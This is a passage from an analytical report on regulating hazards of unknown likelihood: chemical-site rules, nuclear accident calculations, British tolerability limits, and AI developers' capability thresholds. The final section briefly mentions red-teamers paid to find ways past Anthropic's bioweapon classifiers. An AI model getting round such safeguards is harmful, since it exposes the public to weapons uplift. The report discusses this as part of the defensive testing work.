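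Planners may leave out an accident in the rarest class only if its rarity depends on at least one passive barrier, such as a wall, or on two independent technical barriers. This sensibly guards against wishful estimates, because an operator cannot exclude an accident from the plan just by estimating that it is very unlikely.

The EU also changed its list, which now sets thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes for off-spec ammonium nitrate, compared with 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes for the ordinary fertiliser grade.

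### The American worst case

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the US Risk Management Program, which comes from the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Congress passed the amendments after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Like the EU's rules, the programme applies to sites according to the quantity they store, but its limits for some substances are lower. The limit for chlorine is 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes), about a ninth of the EU's.

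Each site must calculate a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that everything in the largest vessel escapes within ten minutes, in a light wind and still air that keep the gas concentrated. It may count passive protection such as a containment wall but not sprinklers, alarms or anything else that has to work on the day. For a flammable gas, it assumes that the whole contents form a cloud and that 10% of the energy goes into the blast. EPA's guidance gives a simple equation for how far from the explosion the pressure wave could still injure people with flying glass:

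*D* = 17 × (0.1 × *W* × *H* / *H*_TNT)^(1/3)

*D* is the distance in metres, *W* is the mass of gas in kilograms, and *H* and *H*_TNT are the heat released per kilogram of the gas and of TNT. Because *D* is proportional to the cube root of *W*, a company must cut its stock to an eighth to halve the distance.

The worst case decides how strict some of the duties are. If it would not reach anywhere the public might be, and the site has had no accident with serious effects outside the fence in five years, the operator qualifies for the lightest requirements. Otherwise the operator must also analyse at least one less extreme and more likely accident, and may take its active safety systems into account when doing so.

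### The objection that worst cases ignore likelihood

A well-maintained tank and a rusting one of the same size have the same worst-case distance. Critics say the worst-case distance frightens people about events that will almost never happen and gives companies no credit for preventing them. The OECD makes a similar complaint about nuclear power. It thinks policymakers concentrate on an extreme accident instead of the average risk, and so overlook the harm from the fuels that would replace nuclear power.

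American chlorine figures partly support the critics. Plants that received chlorine in 90-ton rail cars typically reported worst-case distances of around 14 miles. When a train crash at Graniteville, South Carolina, released about 60 tons in 2005, nine people died, and the authorities evacuated everyone within a mile. But EPA's distance is how far away the gas could still cause serious or lasting injury, which is much farther than the distance at which it would kill, and emergency services need to know both.

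Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that the worst case determines who must prepare and for what, and that companies can still consider likelihood when they choose safety measures. The spread in the ASSURANCE teams' estimates also suggests that tank failure rates are too uncertain to excuse anyone from preparing. This reply works well for cheap duties, such as notifying the authorities or writing an emergency plan, but is much weaker for expensive ones. Clearing every house within 14 miles of a chlorine rail car would cost a city enormous sums and prevent very few deaths, so it is better to make such decisions with a rough probability class than with none.

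A more serious problem is that the official worst case may leave out the accident that happens, because a list of substances and quantities covers only the accidents anticipated when it was written. The West Fertilizer Company in Texas had filed a plan with EPA for an ammonia leak. In April 2013 its ammonium nitrate, which was not on EPA's list, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders. The EU's limit of 1,250 tonnes would not have applied either, because the company held far less.

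### Inherently safer design

The reactors at Flixborough converted only about 6% of the cyclohexane on each pass, so the plant had to keep a large amount of it hot and circulating. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued in a 1978 article called *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* that engineers should ask whether the plant needed so much cyclohexane before adding the alarms and stronger pipes that most of them would have chosen.

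This approach is called inherently safer design. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form (cooler or more dilute, for example), or simplify the plant so that there are fewer ways to make a mistake. Bhopal shows how much storing less can matter. The tank that leaked held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, roughly 270 times the present EU limit of 150 kilograms. The factory used the chemical only as an intermediate in making a pesticide and did not have to store it in bulk. DuPont later redesigned one of its own processes to use up methyl isocyanate almost as soon as it was made.

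Inherently safer design suits hazards of unknown frequency because it reduces the harm from an accident whatever the cause. An engineer who removes 90% of the chlorine from a tank does not need to know whether rust, sabotage or a reversing lorry is most likely to rupture it. Tonnage thresholds encourage companies to store less, because a company that cuts its stock below a threshold has fewer duties.

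Duties based on quantity can also encourage companies to move the danger elsewhere. A plant with a smaller chlorine tank needs more deliveries, and each one brings a lorry full of chlorine through town and requires someone to connect a hose. Substitutes may have hazards of their own. Chlorofluorocarbons became popular in refrigerators because they replaced ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which had poisoned people in their homes. By the standards of the time they were an excellent example of inherently safer design, and nobody knew that they would damage the ozone layer.

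### The 2024 American amendments

US regulators have argued for years about whether to make companies consider safer designs. EPA issued new requirements in 2017, partly in response to the explosion in West, Texas, and withdrew most of them in 2019 before many had taken effect. It restored and extended them in 2024. The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical manufacturers in the programme to analyse safer technologies and alternatives, and requires some of them to adopt at least one protective measure.

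EPA is now trying to undo much of this. It announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule, and on 24 February 2026 it published a proposal to cut the rule back. The comment period has closed and a final rule is expected later in 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary from August. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a briefing by the campaign group Earthjustice, still described the rollback as a proposal in late September. The 2024 rule remains the law until EPA makes the rollback final, and several of its duties are due to begin in May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

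EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) justifies the change partly by a lack of "specific data" showing that the requirements would reduce accidental releases or have reduced them. It is unfair to expect evidence that requirements have reduced releases before they take effect. Even after they do, an effect would be hard to detect. Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents at these sites since 2004, or roughly 130 a year. If the requirements prevented a tenth of them, the yearly total would fall by about 13, while chance alone typically moves it by about 11 in either direction. Distinguishing the effect from chance would take years of data, and far longer for the rare disasters that are the main reason for the requirements.

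Under the Seveso directive, the operator must show that it has done enough. EPA's approach also reverses this burden of proof. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, a campaigner recalls that officials repeatedly asked her group to prove why the rule should stay.

EPA has a better argument on cost. It expects the rollback to save companies about $240 million a year, and Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) notes that the agency also cites a decline in reportable accidents. Earthjustice's own totals since 2004 are 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage, or about five deaths and $300 million a year. US agencies value preventing a death at about $13 million, which brings the total yearly loss to around $370 million. The duties would have to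 prevent about two thirds of that loss to justify their cost. Counting injuries and evacuations would lower that share, but few safety rules are so effective. The case for the 2024 rule therefore depends heavily on disasters worse than any in the record. Bhopal showed that such disasters are possible, but neither side can say how likely they are.

In October, EPA also delayed a related rule on spills into water, moving the deadline for sites' response plans from June 2027 to June 2030 (National Law Review, *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements*, 2026). The rule covers sites that hold at least 1,000 times a substance's reportable quantity (the amount whose release a company must report) and are within half a mile of navigable water or a route to it. Covered sites that could cause substantial harm must plan for a worst-case spill. This trigger is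 better than tonnage alone because it also depends on what a spill might reach.

### Hydrogen in new places

Industry uses about 100 million tonnes of hydrogen a year, mostly in refineries and fertiliser plants, and engineers understand well how it burns. It ignites at concentrations in air of about 4% to 75%, compared with 5% to 15% for methane, the main component of natural gas, and a much weaker spark can set it off. It can also make some steels brittle, but it is so light that it rises and disperses quickly in the open. Engineers lack experience of hydrogen in filling stations and homes, where the people handling it are not trained chemical workers.

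The EU's 5-tonne limit for hydrogen suits factories better than new uses such as filling stations. EPA's equation gives a worst-case blast distance of about 400 metres for 5 tonnes of hydrogen and about 185 metres for half a tonne. A filling station with half a tonne would be far below the EU limit, but it may have houses and shops all around it. The equation probably exaggerates both distances, since much of the gas would rise away before an explosion.

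For homes, British researchers tried to fill the gap with models. The government's Hy4Heat programme estimated in 2021 that switching homes from natural gas to hydrogen would cause about four times as many gas explosions if nothing else changed. It also estimated that valves that shut off the supply when gas flows too fast would bring the number of injuries down to about the present level. These estimates are useful for choosing between designs, but they depend on assumptions about leaks, and nobody has yet heated houses with hydrogen for long.

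The OECD argues that poorly measured hydrogen risks do not by themselves justify using the precautionary principle. It recommends gradual trials, with more caution for uses that are more uncertain or could do more harm. This seems right for most uses, because a hydrogen explosion is local and a government can stop a trial that goes badly. But trials will not show how often rare accidents happen. The world has roughly a thousand hydrogen stations. By the rule of three, they would have to run for about 3,000 years without a serious explosion to confirm a rate below one per million station-years.

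Trials are better at finding mistakes that engineers can fix. In June 2019 a hydrogen station outside Oslo exploded. The blast set off the airbags of a passing car and slightly injured two people. Investigators found that someone had not properly tightened the bolts on a high-pressure tank. The manufacturer shut down other stations of the same design and checked their bolts.

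## Nuclear power: calculated accident rates and limits on tolerable risk

Nuclear power stations, like hydrogen stations, cannot run long enough to prove that serious accidents are rare. By 1975 American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melting. By the rule of three, this record showed only that the rate was probably below 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor-year. The country expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, and a rate of 1.5% would have meant an average of three meltdowns every two years.

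Engineers understood how a reactor core could melt. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and operators can stop that reaction within seconds. But the radioactive fragments left in the fuel keep producing heat, at first a few per cent of the normal output, so pumps must keep water flowing through the core. If the water stops for long enough, the fuel melts at about 2,800°C and radioactive material may escape. Nobody had seen this happen at such a plant, but pumps and valves fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured, so engineers used those rates to calculate how often meltdowns would occur.

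### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, called the initiating event, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 10 years. It has two backup systems, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed.

| Backup A | Backup B | Rate per year | Result |
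|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 | No accident |
| Fails | Works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | Near miss, about once in 1,000 years |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Core melts, once in 100,000 years |

Engineers can calculate the last figure without observing the reactor for 100,000 years. A thousand tests of each backup would produce about ten failures, which is enough for a fair estimate of its failure rate.

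A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. An engineer might begin with "backup A delivers no water" and find three possible causes. The pump fails to start in 4 of every 1,000 demands, a valve sticks in 3, and in another 3 somebody has left a valve shut after maintenance. Any one of these would stop the water, so the engineer adds their probabilities and gets 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. If the system had two pumps and needed only one, both would have to fail to stop the water, so the engineer would multiply their probabilities.

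Multiplying is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose that once in 1,000 demands something disables both backups together, such as a flood or a power cut. The rate of core melts is then

0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001) = 0.00011 per year

or once in about 9,000 years instead of once in 100,000. The shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure, now accounts for ten of every eleven meltdowns. A third backup that the same flood would disable is nearly worthless, because the rate would still be about once in 10,000 years. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would reduce the rate to about once in 17,000 years.

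Engineers therefore distinguish redundancy (having spares) from diversity (having spares that work differently). *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a booklet for the public from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates the difference with two emergency water pumps that depend on the same electricity supply. An inspector who finds this may demand that one of them be driven by steam.

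Diversity helps less with complicated equipment. In experiments with computer programs, designers who worked independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. In the 1992 edition of the booklet, HSE would not accept a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 demands for safety software, and insisted on a simpler, hard-wired backup system.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full calculation of accident rates for nuclear power stations. The study, often called WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

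Earlier official studies had described how bad an accident could be without showing how unlikely it was, and opponents of nuclear power often quoted them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the government hired a contractor in the 1960s to estimate the probability of a major accident from the short operating record. The contractor could conclude only that such an accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which would still allow up to two a year with 1,000 reactors operating.

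Rasmussen's team examined thousands of possible accident sequences and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors would therefore have one every 200 years on average. The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. It estimated the chance of an accident with ten or more deaths at about 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and of one with 1,000 or more at 1 in 100 million. The team wrote in its summary that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 Americans as a meteorite was. But these figures included only deaths soon after an accident, not deaths from cancer years later.

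The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which put the core-melt rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. American reactors had run for 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, but that was too short a record to test even this wide range. They had a 95% chance of getting through that period without a meltdown if the rate was 1 in 4,000, and an 82% chance if it was 1 in 1,000.

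Critics attacked the figures so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. The committee praised the use of event trees and fault trees but, according to the NRC's own history, called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also criticised the summary's "soothing tones" and concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The NRC accepted the criticism in January 1979 and told its staff to be careful with such calculations.

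Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Designers had worried mainly about a large pipe suddenly breaking, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The American Nuclear Society credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation.

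### Core melts against the calculation

Since Three Mile Island, two more accidents have melted power reactor cores, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year they should have had about one meltdown. They have had three accidents and five melted cores, and a wider count would add a few smaller fuel melts, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France.

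Three accidents when one was expected could be bad luck, since chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time. Five melted cores would be much harder to explain by chance if they were independent events, but one tsunami caused three of them.

The Chernobyl reactor was also a Soviet design that the American study did not cover. Britain would not have licensed it, according to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), because under some conditions the reaction sped up when the cooling water turned to steam. American reactors alone have had one meltdown in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 22%.

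The estimate was therefore probably too low for the world as a whole, by a factor of perhaps three to five. That is a respectable result for an event that no such plant had ever had, although it doesn't show that the Lewis committee was wrong about the uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an early defence of the study, claimed that the results were most likely quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. That limit on the error has held up better than the claim that the results were pessimistic.

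The study's estimate of the cost of an accident was much less accurate. It put the maximum property damage at about $14 billion, or roughly $60 billion in 2011 prices, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination after Fukushima would cost 13.5 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, excluding work at the plant itself. Japan's strict clean-up standards explain part of the difference, but Rasmussen's team had also analysed reactors one at a time, and three failed together at Fukushima.

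The Fukushima accident was a large common-cause failure. An earthquake cut the power lines to the site, and less than an hour later the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment and knocked out 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators. If 12 generators each failed independently once in 100 demands, they would all fail together once in 10^24 demands. That calculation is useless for Fukushima because the generators were behind the same low sea wall, so one tsunami could disable them together.

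An event tree covers only the accidents somebody thought of, and a shared cause is one example of what it can miss. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove it had included every important accident, but argued that its systematic search made a serious omission unlikely. This was a reasonable hope, but the team could not confirm it with a fault tree.

### Learning from near misses

Engineers can check their trees against failures that stop short of an accident. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and an operator noticed the open valve in time to prevent damage. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three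 Mile Island before the accident.

The failure at Davis-Besse was a precursor event, a minor failure that shares part of its causal chain with a much worse one. Precursors are far more common than meltdowns, so analysts can count them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, if inspectors find that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts set its chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk for that period.

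Suppose backup A in the worked example turns out to have been broken for half a year. The chance of losing normal cooling in that time was 0.05, and only backup B could then have prevented a meltdown. Including the shared cause, the chance of a meltdown was about 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.001), or 1 in 1,800. That is ten times the normal risk for half a year, although no accident happened and nobody outside the plant would have noticed the fault.

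Analysts can estimate the rate of meltdowns by adding up these probabilities for all the precursors in a period and dividing by the number of reactor-years. The NRC's first results, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and implied a rate between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year, at least 30 times Rasmussen's figure. A few events accounted for most of the total, including Three Mile Island and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. A worker started the Browns Ferry fire with a candle while checking for air leaks, and it burned through cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling.

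At a rate of one meltdown per 600 reactor-years, American reactors would have had about seven more meltdowns since 1979, but they have had none. The first estimate was probably too high, as the industry said at the time, and plants probably also became much safer after Three Mile Island, because the NRC ordered many changes to training, instruments and equipment.

Precursors remain useful for finding particular dangers even when the total is unreliable. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the plant's problems had created roughly a 1 in 170 chance of core damage over the previous year, a danger that a count of accidents would have missed.

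### How much risk to allow

A calculated accident rate is of little use to a regulator who has not decided what rate is low enough. The NRC made that decision in 1986, when it adopted two safety goals. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. According to the Reactor Safety Study, accidents of all kinds killed about 1 in 1,600 Americans in 1969, so the first goal would limit the added risk to about 1 in 1.6 million a year.

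NRC staff also use a simpler target of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. If every American reactor only just met it, the country would have about one such accident a century. This target and the 1986 goals are aims for the regulator, not legal limits on each plant. The 1986 goals count only deaths, so an accident that killed nobody but emptied several towns for years would have almost no effect on whether they were met. The radiation at Fukushima did nearly that, and far more people died from the evacuation than from the radiation.

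The British limits came from a public inquiry into plans for the Sizewell B reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE responded with the 1988 booklet. It used "tolerable" for a risk that people will live with in return for some benefit, as long as someone controls it and keeps reducing it. An "acceptable" risk is one that people will take more or less as it is.

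| Risk of death per year | What HSE uses it for | Comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | The riskiest jobs in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public, from any large industrial plant | Road accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near new nuclear power stations, added in 1992 | Accidents at work in the safest industries |
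| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable level | Gas fires and explosions at home |

HSE based these figures on risks that people in Britain already ran. No calculation shows that 1 in 10,000 is the right limit, and people put up with road deaths partly because they choose to travel. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter than the limit for workers because workers have some choice about the risk and the public includes especially vulnerable people.

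In practice the upper limits have little effect. British construction workers had a risk of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, and HSE says the limits "rarely bite". The Dutch limit for homes near chemical plants is one in a million, a hundred times stricter than the British maximum for the public. But British operators below the maximum must still reduce the risk further where this is reasonable, while Dutch operators who meet their limit need not.

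HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure came from a study of the oil and chemical sites on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Ministers had judged the risk from these sites to be only just tolerable after improvements.

### As low as reasonably practicable

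When a risk falls between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, a British operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, brought after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The judges said the risk had to be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and the employer could refuse a precaution only by showing that these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

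A cost must therefore be much larger than the benefit before an operator can refuse to pay it. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry group's summary of HSE's position, expresses this as a formula. An operator may refuse a measure if

cost / benefit > *DF*

where *DF* is the disproportion factor. HSE has never set a formula for choosing *DF*. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE says only that the factor should rise with the risk and that the disproportion must always be gross. Its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

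Suppose an explosion at a plant would kill 50 people and has an estimated chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. A new shutdown system would prevent nine out of ten such explosions over the plant's remaining 40 years. The expected number of lives saved is

50 × 0.0001 × 0.9 × 40 = 0.18

British officials value preventing a death at about £2 million, so the benefit is £360,000, ignoring injuries, damage and any discounting of future benefits. A system that cost £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator must install the system because its cost is below the new limit of £3.6 million.

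If the system cost £5 million, the operator could refuse it, but only if its frequency estimate was right. If the true frequency were 1 in 7,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, ten times the benefit would be more than £5 million and the operator would have to pay for the system. Fault trees are rarely accurate enough to distinguish between those two frequencies. HSE therefore expects operators to test how their answer changes with uncertain inputs such as frequency, especially when they use the calculation to argue against a safety measure.

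Economists can fairly object that the disproportion factor wastes money. Spending £3.6 million to save 0.18 lives costs £20 million per life, and the same money might save ten times as many people on the roads. HSE replies that the bias towards safety partly compensates for imprecise estimates. This is a good reason for a high disproportion factor when the estimated frequency of a disaster could be wrong tenfold, but a poor one for falls from ladders, which are common enough to count.

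For most hazards, inspectors compare a plant with recognised good practice instead of making this calculation, and ask for more analysis only when no suitable standard exists. They also ignore whether the company can afford a safety measure, since otherwise a struggling company could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich company could.

### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

Some hazards are too unfamiliar for even a rough fault tree. HSE's 2001 guide sets two conditions for using the precautionary principle in these cases. Officials must have good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. The uncertainty must also be so great that they cannot judge the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue an ordinary risk assessment.

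The "good reason" can be evidence from experience or a "plausible causal hypothesis". Officials can point to a similar activity that is known to be dangerous, or to a sound theory of how the harm would occur, with outside experts checking it where necessary. A credible mechanism can therefore be enough before anyone has observed a case of harm. This threshold is arguably lower than the one in the *Pfizer* judgment, which required scientific data that adequately supported the existence of a risk.

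Officials then replace the unknown likelihood with an assumption. They construct credible scenarios of how the harm could occur, from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and choose a more extreme scenario when they are more uncertain. If they suspect that a chemical causes cancer, they may assume that it does and control it as strictly as a known carcinogen. For the chlorine tank, they might plan for a broken pipe if engineers knew the design well and for a burst tank if the engineers did not.

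HSE also tells officials to give more weight to consequences when a hazard could cause severe harm or affect future generations. They should look for an inherently safer design before considering other controls. If a long and thorough search finds no sign of risk, they may count that as some evidence of safety.

Officials can use this approach when they have no figures, but they still have to judge likelihood when deciding which scenarios are credible. The French experts who left a nitrate explosion out of the plans for Toulouse made such a judgment. HSE also shares the critics' worry that unrealistic worst cases cause needless alarm and expense.

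### Safety cases from Sizewell to Piper Alpha

The operator of a British nuclear plant must set out its accident calculations and the reasons for its design in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI developers have borrowed the idea, dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Inspectors must be satisfied with the case before construction starts and at each later stage. As a plant ages, the operator must compare it with modern standards and justify keeping it open.

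The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a disaster on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. On 6 July 1988 workers on the platform removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not gas-tight. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire.

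Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that government inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety. He recommended that every operator produce a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. An operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. It could not run a platform until HSE had accepted its safety case.

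British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. This is only weak evidence that safety cases work, because Piper Alpha was the only such disaster in about 20 years of British offshore production. Companies and inspectors also made many other changes after 1988, including better permit systems and valves to isolate the pipelines.

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed a military accident. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, in which it rated the risk from that pipe as tolerable.

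Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, so they treated the task as paperwork. They left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. British slaughterhouse inspectors had made a similar mistake with the BSE offal ban.

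Safety engineers call this "paper safety". It is a natural risk when operators have to argue that their own systems are safe, because people trying to prove a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

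Feakins and colleagues want engineers to develop the safety case alongside the system, from the first design until the system is retired, so that their findings can still change the design. The Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years before anyone began its safety case.

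## AI developers: safeguards adopted because a danger could not be ruled out

Unlike the Nimrod, which had flown for decades, a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) has no record of public use when its developer decides whether to release it. The developer therefore has to judge the danger from tests.

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the training could get the missing expertise from an AI model over weeks or months. Nobody knows how often this would succeed. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

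### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. It is an action threshold, like the tonnages in the Seveso directive. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, one threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). OpenAI has a similar policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with two levels called High and Critical.

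Nobody can directly measure whether a model would significantly assist an attacker, whereas an inspector can weigh chlorine. Developers use substitutes such as exam questions, simulated tasks, long sessions with experts, and trials with volunteers. They often test a version of the model that they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what it is able to do. OpenAI warns that even these results are a lower bound on the model's ability, since a user with better tools or more patience might get more help from it.

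Many test results fall between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. On one set of automated biology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ASL-3 threshold and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached it. Scores in between called for more testing. In the meantime, under Anthropic's policy, a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one.

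Uncertainty therefore led to more safeguards, as it does for an EU cheese maker without shelf-life data. However, Anthropic judged its own data, whereas a national authority judges the cheese maker's.

### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.8-times limit

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, before it had decided whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could not rule out the need because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests. The company also wanted to practise running the protections before they became essential.

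The most direct evidence came from a trial that measured "uplift", or how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans, and Anthropic published the averages.

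| Help available | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less in this trial would be an acceptable risk and 5 times or more a significant additional one. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule the danger out. This was sensible with such small groups, because if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have put the uplift above 2.8.

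The upper limit, five times the internet-only group's score, made less sense because it could not have served as a warning in this trial. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic also listed an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and the model passed the 80% mark on one of the two automated tasks. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 knowledge questions, one fewer than its predecessor and far below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Everyone in the trial made at least one critical error in their plan.

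None of this tested whether people could carry out a plan in a laboratory. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how uplift in writing a plan affects what people can do in the real world, and that experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

The decision led Anthropic to add classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions and paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers. To make the model harder to steal, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless questions and add to its computing costs, and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out not to need them.

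### ChatGPT agent and many small steps

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this.

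OpenAI argued that small improvements add up. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and each new one was slightly better. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one may never see a large jump, even though five successive improvements of 15% would double capability.

The test results for this model were modest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, whereas OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But it did no better than earlier models on a set of 350 virology questions. Seven outside experts thought it would most help graduate students with laboratory experience. They said that a beginner would still need practical skills, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a fairly experienced person back by months.

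OpenAI had no trial comparing people with and without access to the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials*, a July 2025 survey of seven leading AI developers, found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent despite the High classification, but it could no longer argue that its model was not capable enough to be dangerous. It assumed that the model might be, and relied on its safeguards. A few weeks later it treated GPT-5 the same way, although it said it again lacked definitive evidence.

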